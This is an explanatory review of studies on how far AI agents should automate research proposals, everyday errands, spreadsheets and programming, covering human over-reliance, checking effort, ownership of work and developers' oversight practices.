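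In the Low group, people who felt more time pressure gave higher scores for exploration, with a correlation of 0.58. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that Low users explored more by generating ideas quickly. But pairing every creativity dimension with every effort dimension at three levels produces over a hundred correlations, and about five would be significant by chance.

### From producing ideas to checking them

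The interviews give a more concrete picture of the work. At all three levels, people said the system saved them effort in finding an idea and writing it up, then left them with a draft to check. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift in effort from ideation to verification. It concerned three things in particular:

- **Citations.** The Writer had a step for correcting missing or misused references, but a reference can be real and still have little to do with the argument. One doctoral student wanted the system to explain why it had included each one.
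- **Methods.** The system told an education researcher to use social network analysis, which maps the ties between people. The researcher didn't know the method well enough to tell whether it suited the question.
- **Feasibility.** A cancer researcher said that some ideas looked impressive but weren't things the team could do. A nutrition scientist thought that promising ideas could turn out quite differently in the lab.

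A finished draft contains choices but not the reasons for them, so it is hard to check for someone who hasn't done the reasoning. Suppose a study plan calls for interviews with 200 nurses. Someone who wrote that plan would know whether the number came from a calculation, an earlier study or a guess. They might also have ruled out doctors because no hospital would give access. Someone who reads the plan in an AI draft sees only "200 nurses" and has to redo the calculation and find out about access. They also don't know which choices are doubtful, so they have to consider them all.

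How much work this takes depends on what the person already knows. A biology student asked the system to specify the length of a piece of biological material and got a range of five to ten kilobase pairs (a unit of DNA length). This was easy to check because it agreed with what the student's supervisor had suggested. The education researcher had nothing to compare the proposed method with. The suggestions that add most to a researcher's knowledge are therefore often the hardest for them to check.

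Revisions can also make earlier checks out of date. A student who highlighted one sentence and asked for more detail got a whole new paragraph, which left out important information from the old one. In the open-source example above, the last revision rewrote every section and added six papers, and the student reviewed and downloaded the result within about three minutes, which isn't long enough to read the new papers. The system kept old versions for comparison, but a postdoc in the Medium group found that working out what a request had changed was an extra task.

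Some people stopped checking the text. One doctoral student found it easy to accept as true because it cited papers and sounded reasonable, and added, "I hadn't worked through the reasoning myself." This sounds like over-reliance, but nobody knows how many bad citations or unworkable methods got through at each level, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't check the drafts for mistakes.

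### How strong is the evidence for a shift?

The equal workload totals neither support nor contradict the claim that effort shifted from writing to checking. Someone who spends 20 fewer minutes writing and 20 more checking may report the same workload, and the NASA-TLX has no separate dimension for checking. Nobody in the study wrote a proposal without AI, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift. The log recorded prompts and searches, but not time spent reading references.

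The interviewers may also have encouraged the answer, because their script included a leading question about whether the human role was moving "from mainly writing to more reviewing and evaluating AI-generated content". However, the participants went well beyond agreeing and gave examples of particular methods and citations.

Larger studies of scientists support the general idea. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which those who used AI said they saved nearly seven hours a week on average. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output. It also reports that 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. The survey recruited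 through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Records of actual use give a similar impression. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This measure includes follow-ups unrelated to errors and misses checking done outside the chat. About 45% of the scientists who also answered a survey said time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the study but had no obvious reason to exaggerate this drawback.

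These sources show that scientists spend a substantial part of their time with AI on checking, but none of them compares levels of automation, so they don't show that checking takes more time at higher levels. The models in the proposal study are also far behind the best ones of late 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes with citations, but someone will still have to tell them whether a particular laboratory has the equipment, money or access to patients that a plan requires.

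Several participants also regretted losing the work that the system took over. A postdoc called writing a literature review tedious but said that it led to discoveries. A research scientist worried that people's skills would erode without their noticing, and pointed out that pilots who use autopilots have to keep training so that they can take over. Bainbridge made the same argument about process plants. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat every reduction in mental effort as an improvement, which is sensible, though a half-hour session is too short to show whether anyone's skills decline.

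### The quality of the proposals

Liu and colleagues didn't have judges compare the finished proposals across the three levels. The CSI doesn't measure quality, so the study can't show whether Intensive users' corrections improved their proposals or whether Low users' proposals had more flaws.

Some participants were glad to get a structure for scattered thoughts, while others found the ideas repetitive or too close to earlier research. In a small test before the study, three researchers each ranked a proposal from the system against proposals from ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenAI's Deep Research. All three ranked Deep Research first, and two ranked the system second and one ranked it third.

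Another of the team's tests shows the risk of replacing human judges with language models to save money. The researchers generated ten pairs of proposals. In each pair, one was written with access to retrieved papers and the other without. Three language models unanimously preferred the version with retrieved papers in eight pairs. The human judges preferred it in four, preferred the other version in two and couldn't decide on the remaining four, often because both proposals were too general.

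Even expert ratings of a proposal may not predict how the research turns out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 43 researchers each spent roughly 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. Reviewers then judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ideas from language models that were rated highly novel as proposals did not live up to that rating once carried out. A researcher who checks only whether a proposal sounds new and plausible could therefore approve one that later fails.

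People probably need to check the study plan most closely. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from language-model agents with those in human papers and found that the agents matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. A mismatch isn't necessarily a flaw, since two good researchers may plan the same study differently. But compared with the rate at which human ideas matched, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still weakest on research plans, while Llama 4 Scout stayed at about a third of the human rate on every part of the proposal.

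More ideas also create more work later on. A research scientist in the Low group said the tool made it "too easy to come up with research ideas" and produced more ideas than one person could pursue. Hall reports that in the survey of 637 scientists, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The biggest question for science funders and policymakers, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, automating more of the proposal stage may save a researcher an afternoon without speeding up the field.

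### Who owns the proposal

After the task, each participant divided 100% of the contribution between themselves and the AI, then classified the proposal. Eight of the 51 participants called their proposal human work, 16 called it AI work and 27 called it co-created. Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests on these answers because the groups were too small.

The interviews suggest that some people credited the proposal to whoever had the original idea, while others credited it to whoever turned that idea into a plan. Two doctoral students in the Intensive group had the same controls and described a similar division of labour, and both said that the main idea was theirs. One took 70% of the credit because the AI had only polished the idea. The other gave the AI 80% because it had supplied the technical details, which that student considered the most important part.

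Some Low users claimed credit for their ideas despite having fewer controls. One put their share of the idea at 90%, and another regarded the proposal as co-created because they had chosen the proteins and molecules for a combined drug treatment before they started. A third, who had typed in only a few keywords, credited the AI with a very good seed idea. How much credit people claimed seems to have depended more on what they brought to the session than on what the system let them do during it.

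The study's design may explain why the level of control had little effect on ownership. Everyone could edit the seed idea, so the levels didn't vary the user's chance to be original. The Writer also produced the first full draft at every level, so the AI did most of the execution in all three groups. If people base their sense of ownership on originality and execution, the levels differed too little on either to change it much. A version in which the agents chose the idea, or one in which the person wrote the first draft, would be a stronger test.

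Writers in other studies define ownership in similar ways. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with an AI writing assistant, some participants described ownership as seeing their own ideas in the text, and others as having done the writing themselves. Which definition a writer uses may depend on the kind of text. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier work in which academic writers cared most about ideas and content, and creative writers about form and language. In a research proposal, though, the method is part of both the idea and the execution. The student who gave the AI 80% also cared about content, and thought the AI had supplied the content that mattered.

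These answers also concern credit, which isn't the same as feeling that something is "mine". *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) calls that feeling psychological ownership and separates it from legal ownership. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) explains that psychological ownership can grow out of control over the work, close knowledge of it and the effort a person has put in. The three levels directly changed only control, and half an hour leaves little time to gain close knowledge or put in much effort. Researchers who spend months on a proposal might feel differently about it.

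People can also claim credit for writing they don't feel they own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of a message AI had written for them but still didn't name the AI as its author. In the proposal study, 16 people readily said their proposal was AI work, but they were answering a private survey about a draft they didn't have to submit. 许 reports that Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, sees a huge gap between how much scientists use AI to write published research and how often they acknowledge it. Most journals allow such use if authors declare it, but few do.

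Responsibility doesn't depend on the percentages either. A Low user pointed out that whoever submits a paper has to answer for what it contains, so the student who gave the AI 80% of the credit would still be responsible for all of the citations.

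## Everyday errands: editing the agent's plan and approving its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used six errands to test whether people who can correct an agent get better results from it, and whether they become better at judging when to trust it. An errand such as setting an alarm or paying a card bill has a right result, so mistakes can be counted, unlike the bad citations and unworkable methods that people let through in research proposals, which have no answer key.

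The agent writes a plan and then carries it out one step at a time. For each of these two stages, the researchers either automated it or let the user take part, with 60 to 64 people in each of the four combinations. The 248 participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and each did all six errands in random order.

When planning and execution were both automatic, the agent ran at about level 7 of the ten-level list. People who controlled the execution had to approve each action, which is level 5. People who could only edit the plan had a lot of control over what the agent would do but none over how it carried out the plan.

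### The errands and the controls

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and worked with simulated services such as a bank and an airline. Its plan was a numbered list with sub-steps. It turned each main step and its sub-steps into exactly one action, a rule that caused one of the faults described below.

| Task | Errand | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros | Faulty: both transactions are in one main step |
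| 2 | Check a credit card debt, pay $12,000 towards it and look up coming bills | Faulty: no step to find the full card number |
| 3 | Book a television repair | Faulty: the last step matches none of the agent's actions |
| 4 | Set a 7:30 alarm for weekdays, then move Thursday's to 8 p.m. | Correct |
| 5 | Book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and an evening flight back | Correct |
| 6 | Plan a week in Japan with hotels under 10,000 yen a night | Correct, but the agent then tends to pick the wrong itinerary |

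People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite any line, add a step, delete a step along with its sub-steps, or split one main step into two. They could also open a list of the actions available to the agent. A tutorial had explained the format, including the rule of one action per step.

People who controlled execution saw each proposed action on a card, such as "create alarm" with the hour and days filled in. They could approve it, type feedback and get a new proposal, or override it by choosing another action and filling in the details themselves. After the action ran, they could ask for another try or move on. They couldn't return to the plan or insert an action.

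### What the controls fixed and what they broke

The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result. Harmless extras, such as a second flight search, didn't count against them.

| Task | Fully automatic | Control of execution | Control of plan | Control of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2, card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3, repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
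| 4, alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5, flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6, trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In task 1, the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars, because it took only one action for the step that contained both. People couldn't fix this by approving or overriding actions, since an override replaces an action and doesn't add one. The fix was to split the step, which took one click and a line of text. Of the 121 people who could edit the plan, only about 14 ended up with both transactions done.

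Editing lowered success most in task 4, where the plan was already correct. Success fell from 95% to 75% when execution was automatic, and from 89% to 82% when people also approved the actions. When He and colleagues excluded the plans that people had made worse, success was 94% and 88% respectively, so those plans account for nearly all of the loss.

Participants may have spoiled some of the plans by accident. They asked for an undo function, and the button they used most deleted a step and everything under it (394 times, against 183 for adding and 126 for splitting). Editing may also have done slightly more damage than the table shows, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which only people who could edit plans could do.

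Control of the execution made a significant difference to success only in task 6, the Japan trip. The plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people had to approve that choice, success rose from 6% to 23%. More than three-quarters of them still finished with the wrong trip, although they could compare the agent's choice with the request.

He and colleagues had predicted that letting people control either stage would improve results, but the data supported neither prediction. They still conclude that controlling the execution brings more consistent benefits than controlling the plan. That conclusion depends heavily on task 6. In tasks 4 and 5, people who controlled only the execution did six or seven points worse than the fully automatic agent, though these differences may be due to chance.

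The controls also took effort. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who controlled the execution reported more effort. Both kinds of control made people less confident in the stage they controlled. The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes, but the group with both controls needed longer, so they paid that group for ten extra minutes. Its average success was two points higher than the fully automatic agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

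### Trust that didn't depend on the plan

For each errand, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, yes or no. An expert had rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. The measure of calibrated trust in the plan combines the two:

CT(plan) = I(trust = yes and quality = 5) + I(trust = no and quality < 5)

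I(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. At most one of the two statements can be true, so each judgement scores 1 or 0, and a group's average is the share of people who judged the plan correctly. A similar measure for the execution is 1 when a person trusts a correct result or distrusts a wrong one.

The groups' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 for the three faulty plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the three correct ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit, where every participant had the same plan, the scores imply that people trusted about 87% of both the faulty and the correct plans. Their trust didn't depend on the plan's quality, so the gap in scores isn't evidence that they judged well on the easy tasks and poorly on the hard ones.

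The overall averages fit this too. All four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51, and someone who answered "yes" every time would score 0.50 because half of the plans were correct. He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to the plans' plausibility, since every plan was orderly and covered most of the request. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

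The measure has a weakness, however. It compares people's trust with the expert's rating, although the question was about the outcome. The fully automatic group shows how far apart these can be:

| Task | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded | Judged the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, currency | 89% | 0% | 48% |
| 2, card bill | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| 3, repair | 90% | 44% | 51% |
| 4, alarm | 94% | 95% | 94% |
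| 5, flights | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| 6, trip | 81% | 6% | 37% |

In task 2, the card payment, the expert considered the plan faulty, so everyone who trusted it counted as wrong, but the agent paid the bill correctly in 78% of cases. (According to an appendix, the agent couldn't do the whole job without the missing step, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) In task 6, the trip, people who trusted the plan counted as right, but the outcome was nearly always wrong. The scores therefore overstate misplaced trust in task 2 and hide it in task 6.

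People were somewhat better at judging results than plans. In task 1, only 11% of the fully automatic group distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the outcome, which contained only one of the two transactions they had asked for. A missing sale is easier to notice in a list of completed transactions than in a plan that mentions it, but by the time people could see that list, the agent had already spent the money on euros.

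The data also didn't support the other two predictions, which were that control would improve calibration. Average calibrated trust in the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.66 across the groups. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging the results.

Trusting the faulty plans and accepting the wrong itinerary are both over-reliance. Spoiling the alarm plan is a form of under-reliance, because people changed a plan that was already right, whether out of doubt, by accident or because they thought the edit buttons were there to be used. Being able to edit a plan doesn't help people judge whether it is good, and someone who can't judge that can easily make both errors, leaving a bad plan alone and spoiling a good one while trying to improve it.

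### An old model and invented errands

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and some of the failures are specific to that model and its design. A current agent can take two actions for one step of a plan, so the fault in task 1 would probably never arise. That fault was also an odd test of judgement, because the plan matched the request, which was to buy euros and then sell dollars. A reader could spot the fault only by remembering a formatting rule from the tutorial.

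The stakes were also artificial. Participants could earn an extra five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, while the errands involved thousands of dollars that weren't theirs. Someone planning their own week in Japan knows which day they want to spend in Nara and would be more likely to notice a wrong itinerary. But these participants had been told to check and did only six errands, whereas people who use an agent every day may get used to approving whatever it proposes.

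The design also can't show whether higher stakes make people more careful. Nine people in a pilot had rated how risky the errands felt. All three high-risk errands had faulty plans and all three low-risk ones had correct plans, so the effect of risk can't be separated from the effect of a bad plan.

Better models change how often editing is worthwhile. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's plans are correct, that editing a faulty plan raises the chance of success by *g* points, and that editing a correct plan lowers it by *h* points. Editing helps on average only if

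(1 − p) × g > p × h

With automatic execution, editing the plan gained 10 points in task 1 and lost 20 in task 4. At those rates, editing improves results overall only if more than two-thirds of plans are faulty. When people also approved the actions, the gain was 13 points and the loss 7, which lowers the threshold to about a third. These estimates rest on only two errands, and an undo button alone might reduce the loss considerably. But as agents improve and faulty plans become rarer, asking people to check every plan becomes harder to justify.

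### Changing the plan during the work

One participant said they would rather plan, test, look at the result and then return to the plan. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest that the agent first do a trial run so that people can see what a plan leads to before they change it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes the same frustration among users of other agents, who had little control over the plan after their first prompt and often felt trapped in a run that was going badly. It recommends letting users review and edit the plan before the run, and pause the agent or undo its work later.

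*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for scientists in which planning and execution alternate. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes a plan as a bulleted list. The researcher can edit any step and assign it either to the agent or to themselves. They can let the whole plan run, or they can run one step, remove irrelevant papers from its output, and change the next step before continuing. The work on the five user roles, which Kevin Feng also led, places Cocoa at L2, the collaborator level.

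In a laboratory study, 16 computer scientists worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower than the chat. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use didn't differ significantly. The median for ease of use was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a small loss in ease of use.

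With the chat window, participants spent 54% of the session reading output and 3% asking for changes to it. With Cocoa, they spent 34% reading and 15% correcting output or doing steps themselves. That work is more active than clicking "approve", but nobody scored the results for accuracy, so the study can't show that participants caught more mistakes.

In the laboratory, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and, with more time to think, kept more steps for themselves, such as reading closely, developing arguments and working out the main idea. The science journalists divided the work in a similar way when they looked at mock-ups. The researchers were using a working tool, but seven people is a small sample.

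Alternating between plan and result would help with a fault like the one in task 1, because a user who sees that the agent has bought euros but not sold dollars could add the missing step and run it. This approach works best where a mistake does little harm, as in a search for papers, which anyone can repeat. It helps much less with a payment or an email, because the user may not discover the mistake until the money or message has been sent.

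A plan that keeps changing is also harder to follow. *Plover* (2026) presents an interface for agents that operate a computer through its screen, with a single editable plan for the whole job. Participants in the study that guided its design struggled to track changes to the plan and to understand how their interventions affected the work in progress. The interface therefore labels each plan as a draft, a proposal or locked, and shows earlier versions as a branching timeline.

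Even a correct edit can break a plan if other steps depend on the one that changed. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, deliberately damaged plans for maths problems and gave a language model instructions for repairing them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the repaired plans led to the right answer, compared with 55% when it rewrote only the damaged part without seeing the rest. When a step was missing, the figures were 86% and 13%.

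The partial repairs left the other steps unchanged, as intended, but the repaired steps often no longer fit with them. A person who edits one line of a plan can easily make the same mistake, and this may have happened in the alarm errand. Cocoa tries to prevent it by replacing the later steps when a user's edit has made them incoherent.

### Noticing a problem and letting it go

He, Kim and colleagues also tested whether better editing tools help people repair plans. Thirteen people at an industry research laboratory had to reach the correct answer using plans that could contain errors. Each plan was shown as a diagram of linked steps. The basic version of the tool let them change the diagram by hand or ask for a whole new plan. The advanced version added tools for rewriting a selected part and for merging or splitting steps automatically.

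The advanced tools saved some effort, but the basic ones led to slightly better plans. The participants initially had little trust in language models and said they usually checked the output. Over sessions of one to nearly three hours, they came to trust the automatic editing tools more and checked less, and towards the end they accepted plausible results without verifying them. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. The thirteen participants were all colleagues from one laboratory, so the study can't show how common the pattern is, but they did know that the plans might be wrong.

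Asking for approval less often might save some of that attention. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that lets users edit the agent's plan, take over its browser at any time, and approve only some of its actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks before it uploads a file and never asks before it scrolls. Clicking a button could be harmless or could place an order, so a separate language model decides whether each click needs approval.

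Twelve people used the system to run three errands at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save money. Half thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping basket, but several wanted it to ask before paying. Many preferred to let the agent work in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

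Some of them noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One person saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough, which is sensible because a missing recipe does little harm. Trusting the aquarium prices was over-reliance if they were wrong, but the cause was different from that of the faulty plans in the currency errand, because this person had spotted the weakness and didn't think it was worth the effort to fix.

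Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much a well-informed user could help. They gave the agent 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. Running on GPT-4o without a user, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly when a second language model played a user who had a human-written plan for each question, and it asked this simulated user for help on only 10% of the questions.

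Better plans and timely help don't explain all of this gain. In 18% of tasks, the simulated user supplied the final answer because the agent gave none. The simulated user also had a reliable solution to compare with the agent's plan, which the participants in the errands lacked. The result shows that letting a person correct the plan can help if that person knows the right way to do the job.

### Asking people what they want

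Most people know what they want from an errand much better than they know how an agent should carry it out. In the Magentic-UI study, participants who edited the plan usually did so to add a preference. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning mode for spreadsheets designed around what users know about their goals. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, first asks questions, such as what period a budget should cover. It then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, without technical details. The user can edit the plan or run only part of it, and the agent changes nothing in the spreadsheet until the user tells it to start.

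In the study, 24 regular spreadsheet users each did one task with the planning mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half made a household budget and a personal schedule, and the other half used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

| | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's requirements given in reply to a question | 44% | 3% |
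| Share given after the agent had changed the spreadsheet | 14% | 41% |
| Messages spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Messages in total | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 asked for any change to the first version of the plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. In the errand study, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. The spreadsheet users probably had less to change because their plans were much shorter and came after they had answered questions. The different tasks and the stronger model may also have contributed.

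Planning moved effort to the start of the job without reducing the total, since people needed fewer corrections but spent more time overall. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without planning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning produced spreadsheets closer to what people wanted, which would explain why they needed fewer corrections. But people were about equally satisfied with both spreadsheets, so they may have just stated their wishes earlier and got a similar result.

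In a direct comparison of the two tools, participants preferred the planning mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because only the planning mode's introduction included a demonstration of its controls. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. Still, people seem to like being consulted even when it makes little difference to the result.

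The study provides little new evidence about over-reliance. A budget or a film choice has no single right answer, and the researchers planted no faults in the plans, so nobody knows whether the 14 people who accepted the first plan unchanged had checked it. Questions about preferences also can't reveal every kind of mistake. In the currency errand, for example, the user had already said exactly what they wanted, but the agent made a mistake in turning its plan into actions.

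## Programming with an assistant and with an agent

Programming is a good test of how much effort an agent saves, because a researcher can set a fixed task, time the developer and run the code to see whether it works. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that works inside a code editor. In Ask mode, Copilot answers questions and the developer decides what to do with the answers, while in Agent mode it edits the files and runs commands itself.

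### Copilot as assistant and as agent

In the experiment, 24 developers did "brownfield onboarding" tasks, the kind of work a company gives a newcomer. "Brownfield" means that the software already exists, so the newcomer has to understand other people's code before changing it. Suppose the task is to add a date filter to a sales report. In Ask mode, a developer might ask where the program builds the report, open that file, request some code, paste it in and run it. In Agent mode, they could describe the filter and wait while Copilot found the file, changed the code and ran it.

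On the condensed ten-level list, Ask mode is at about level 3 or 4, because Copilot suggests and the developer acts. Agent mode is at level 5 if Copilot needs approval before each action, and at about level 7 if the developer has turned on auto-approve.

With the agent, mean completion time fell by 61.7% and the NASA-TLX workload score by 57.4%. Neither the research proposals nor the errands showed savings nearly this large. This may be partly because these developers stopped when they finished a task, while the proposal writers could go on to another proposal.

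The agent's code was not significantly more correct than the code people produced with the assistant. People took less than half as long with the agent, which is a clear gain if the code was similar. But a study of 24 people would probably detect only a large difference in correctness, so the agent's code may have been somewhat better or worse.

Appelt and Glauben also recorded how the developers interacted with Copilot. With the agent, the developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. Appelt and Glauben say this shift raises concerns about over-reliance and skill erosion, but they inferred the over-reliance from the shift and didn't measure it. A developer who waits while the agent works, then reads every change and rejects a bad one, would also look passive for most of the session. The low workload score doesn't show whether the developers over-relied on the agent either,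 since inattention can also lower it.

### Measured time and felt effort

The measured completion time and the developers' self-reported workload score both fell by more than half. The two don't always change together. For example, the essay writers who got paragraph suggestions wrote about a fifth faster but didn't find the work significantly easier.

People can also misjudge how fast they worked. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points, so they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their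 time.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns the tools of early 2025. Even that year, METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. Its later estimates vary widely, depending on the method:

| Period | People | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Random assignment, recorded time | 19% more time |
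| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | The same | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | The same | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 7 METR staff | Analysis of their sessions with a coding agent | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with the agent |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates | 3 times faster (median) |

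Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, and its data are unreliable according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and METR thinks its estimates of AI's benefit are likely too low.

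The self-reports may be too high. METR (2026) surveyed people on the value of their work as well as their speed, and the median answers for value were only 1.4 to 2 times. The value figures are lower partly because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The estimate from the seven staff members' sessions may also be too high because it covers only tasks they chose to do with an agent, and METR (2026) describes it as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

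These figures come from different people, tasks and models, so misjudgement doesn't explain the whole gap between 4% and threefold. Still, asking developers how much time they saved is no substitute for timing them, and neither method measures how tiring the work was. A developer could reasonably prefer a tool that takes slightly longer but requires less concentration.

Agents also make time harder to measure, because developers often do something else while the agent works. For example, a task that takes 30 minutes by hand might take 40 minutes with an agent but need only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. The task takes a third longer from start to finish, but the developer spends two-thirds less time on it. Some participants in METR's second trial had trouble reporting their time for this reason.

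METR's newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by counting only active human time and letting everyone use AI. METR gave participants eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Letting everyone use AI removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but it also means the pilot can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand.

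### Where the saved effort goes

A developer who no longer writes the code still has to tell the agent what to do and check what it did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews about this oversight with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one used agents at least several times a week. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: control set in advance, shared planning, live monitoring and later review.

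Control set in advance means giving the agent its settings and standing instructions before it gets a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another developer maintained a file that explained the project's code to the agent, and considered it their most important asset. Others left the default settings alone, and one couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent. This effort is hard to see in an experiment because someone who spends an hour on such a file may benefit from it in hundreds of later tasks.

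Developers and agents then draft a plan together, question it and split a large job into pieces small enough to test separately. One participant had learned not to leave a whole project to an agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later. Another sometimes gave up explaining and wrote the central few lines of code for the agent to build on.

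The hard part of using an agent is knowing how much to specify. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might only add T to the route, while a good solution would also let the user set how long to stop there. An experienced colleague might think of this without being told. A developer who has to spell out every such detail may save little by using an agent.

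Usage data show a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the main decisions and judged who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt.

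Live monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The developers in the Microsoft study rarely did this. Some glanced at the agent's log, and some noticed trouble only when a run took unusually long. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers watched so little because they handed over small tasks. An agent that finishes in under a minute leaves little to watch, and checking the result is easier. This explanation fits longer jobs less well. A few participants let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, mostly on prototypes or because they were advanced users. An early mistake in a run that long can affect much more of the work.

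Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, often with a *diff*, which marks the changed lines. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed an agent's work more strictly than a person's. Participants were more relaxed about prototypes, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" on something that only had to work in a demonstration.

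Reviewing code is slow for someone who didn't write it. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. The scientists who checked AI-written research proposals had the same problem.

The interviews don't include timings, so they can't show whether the four kinds of oversight take less time than writing the code. They do show that an experiment may miss some of the work, because timing a single task captures the developer's planning and checking during it but not the instructions they wrote the month before or the colleague's review that follows.

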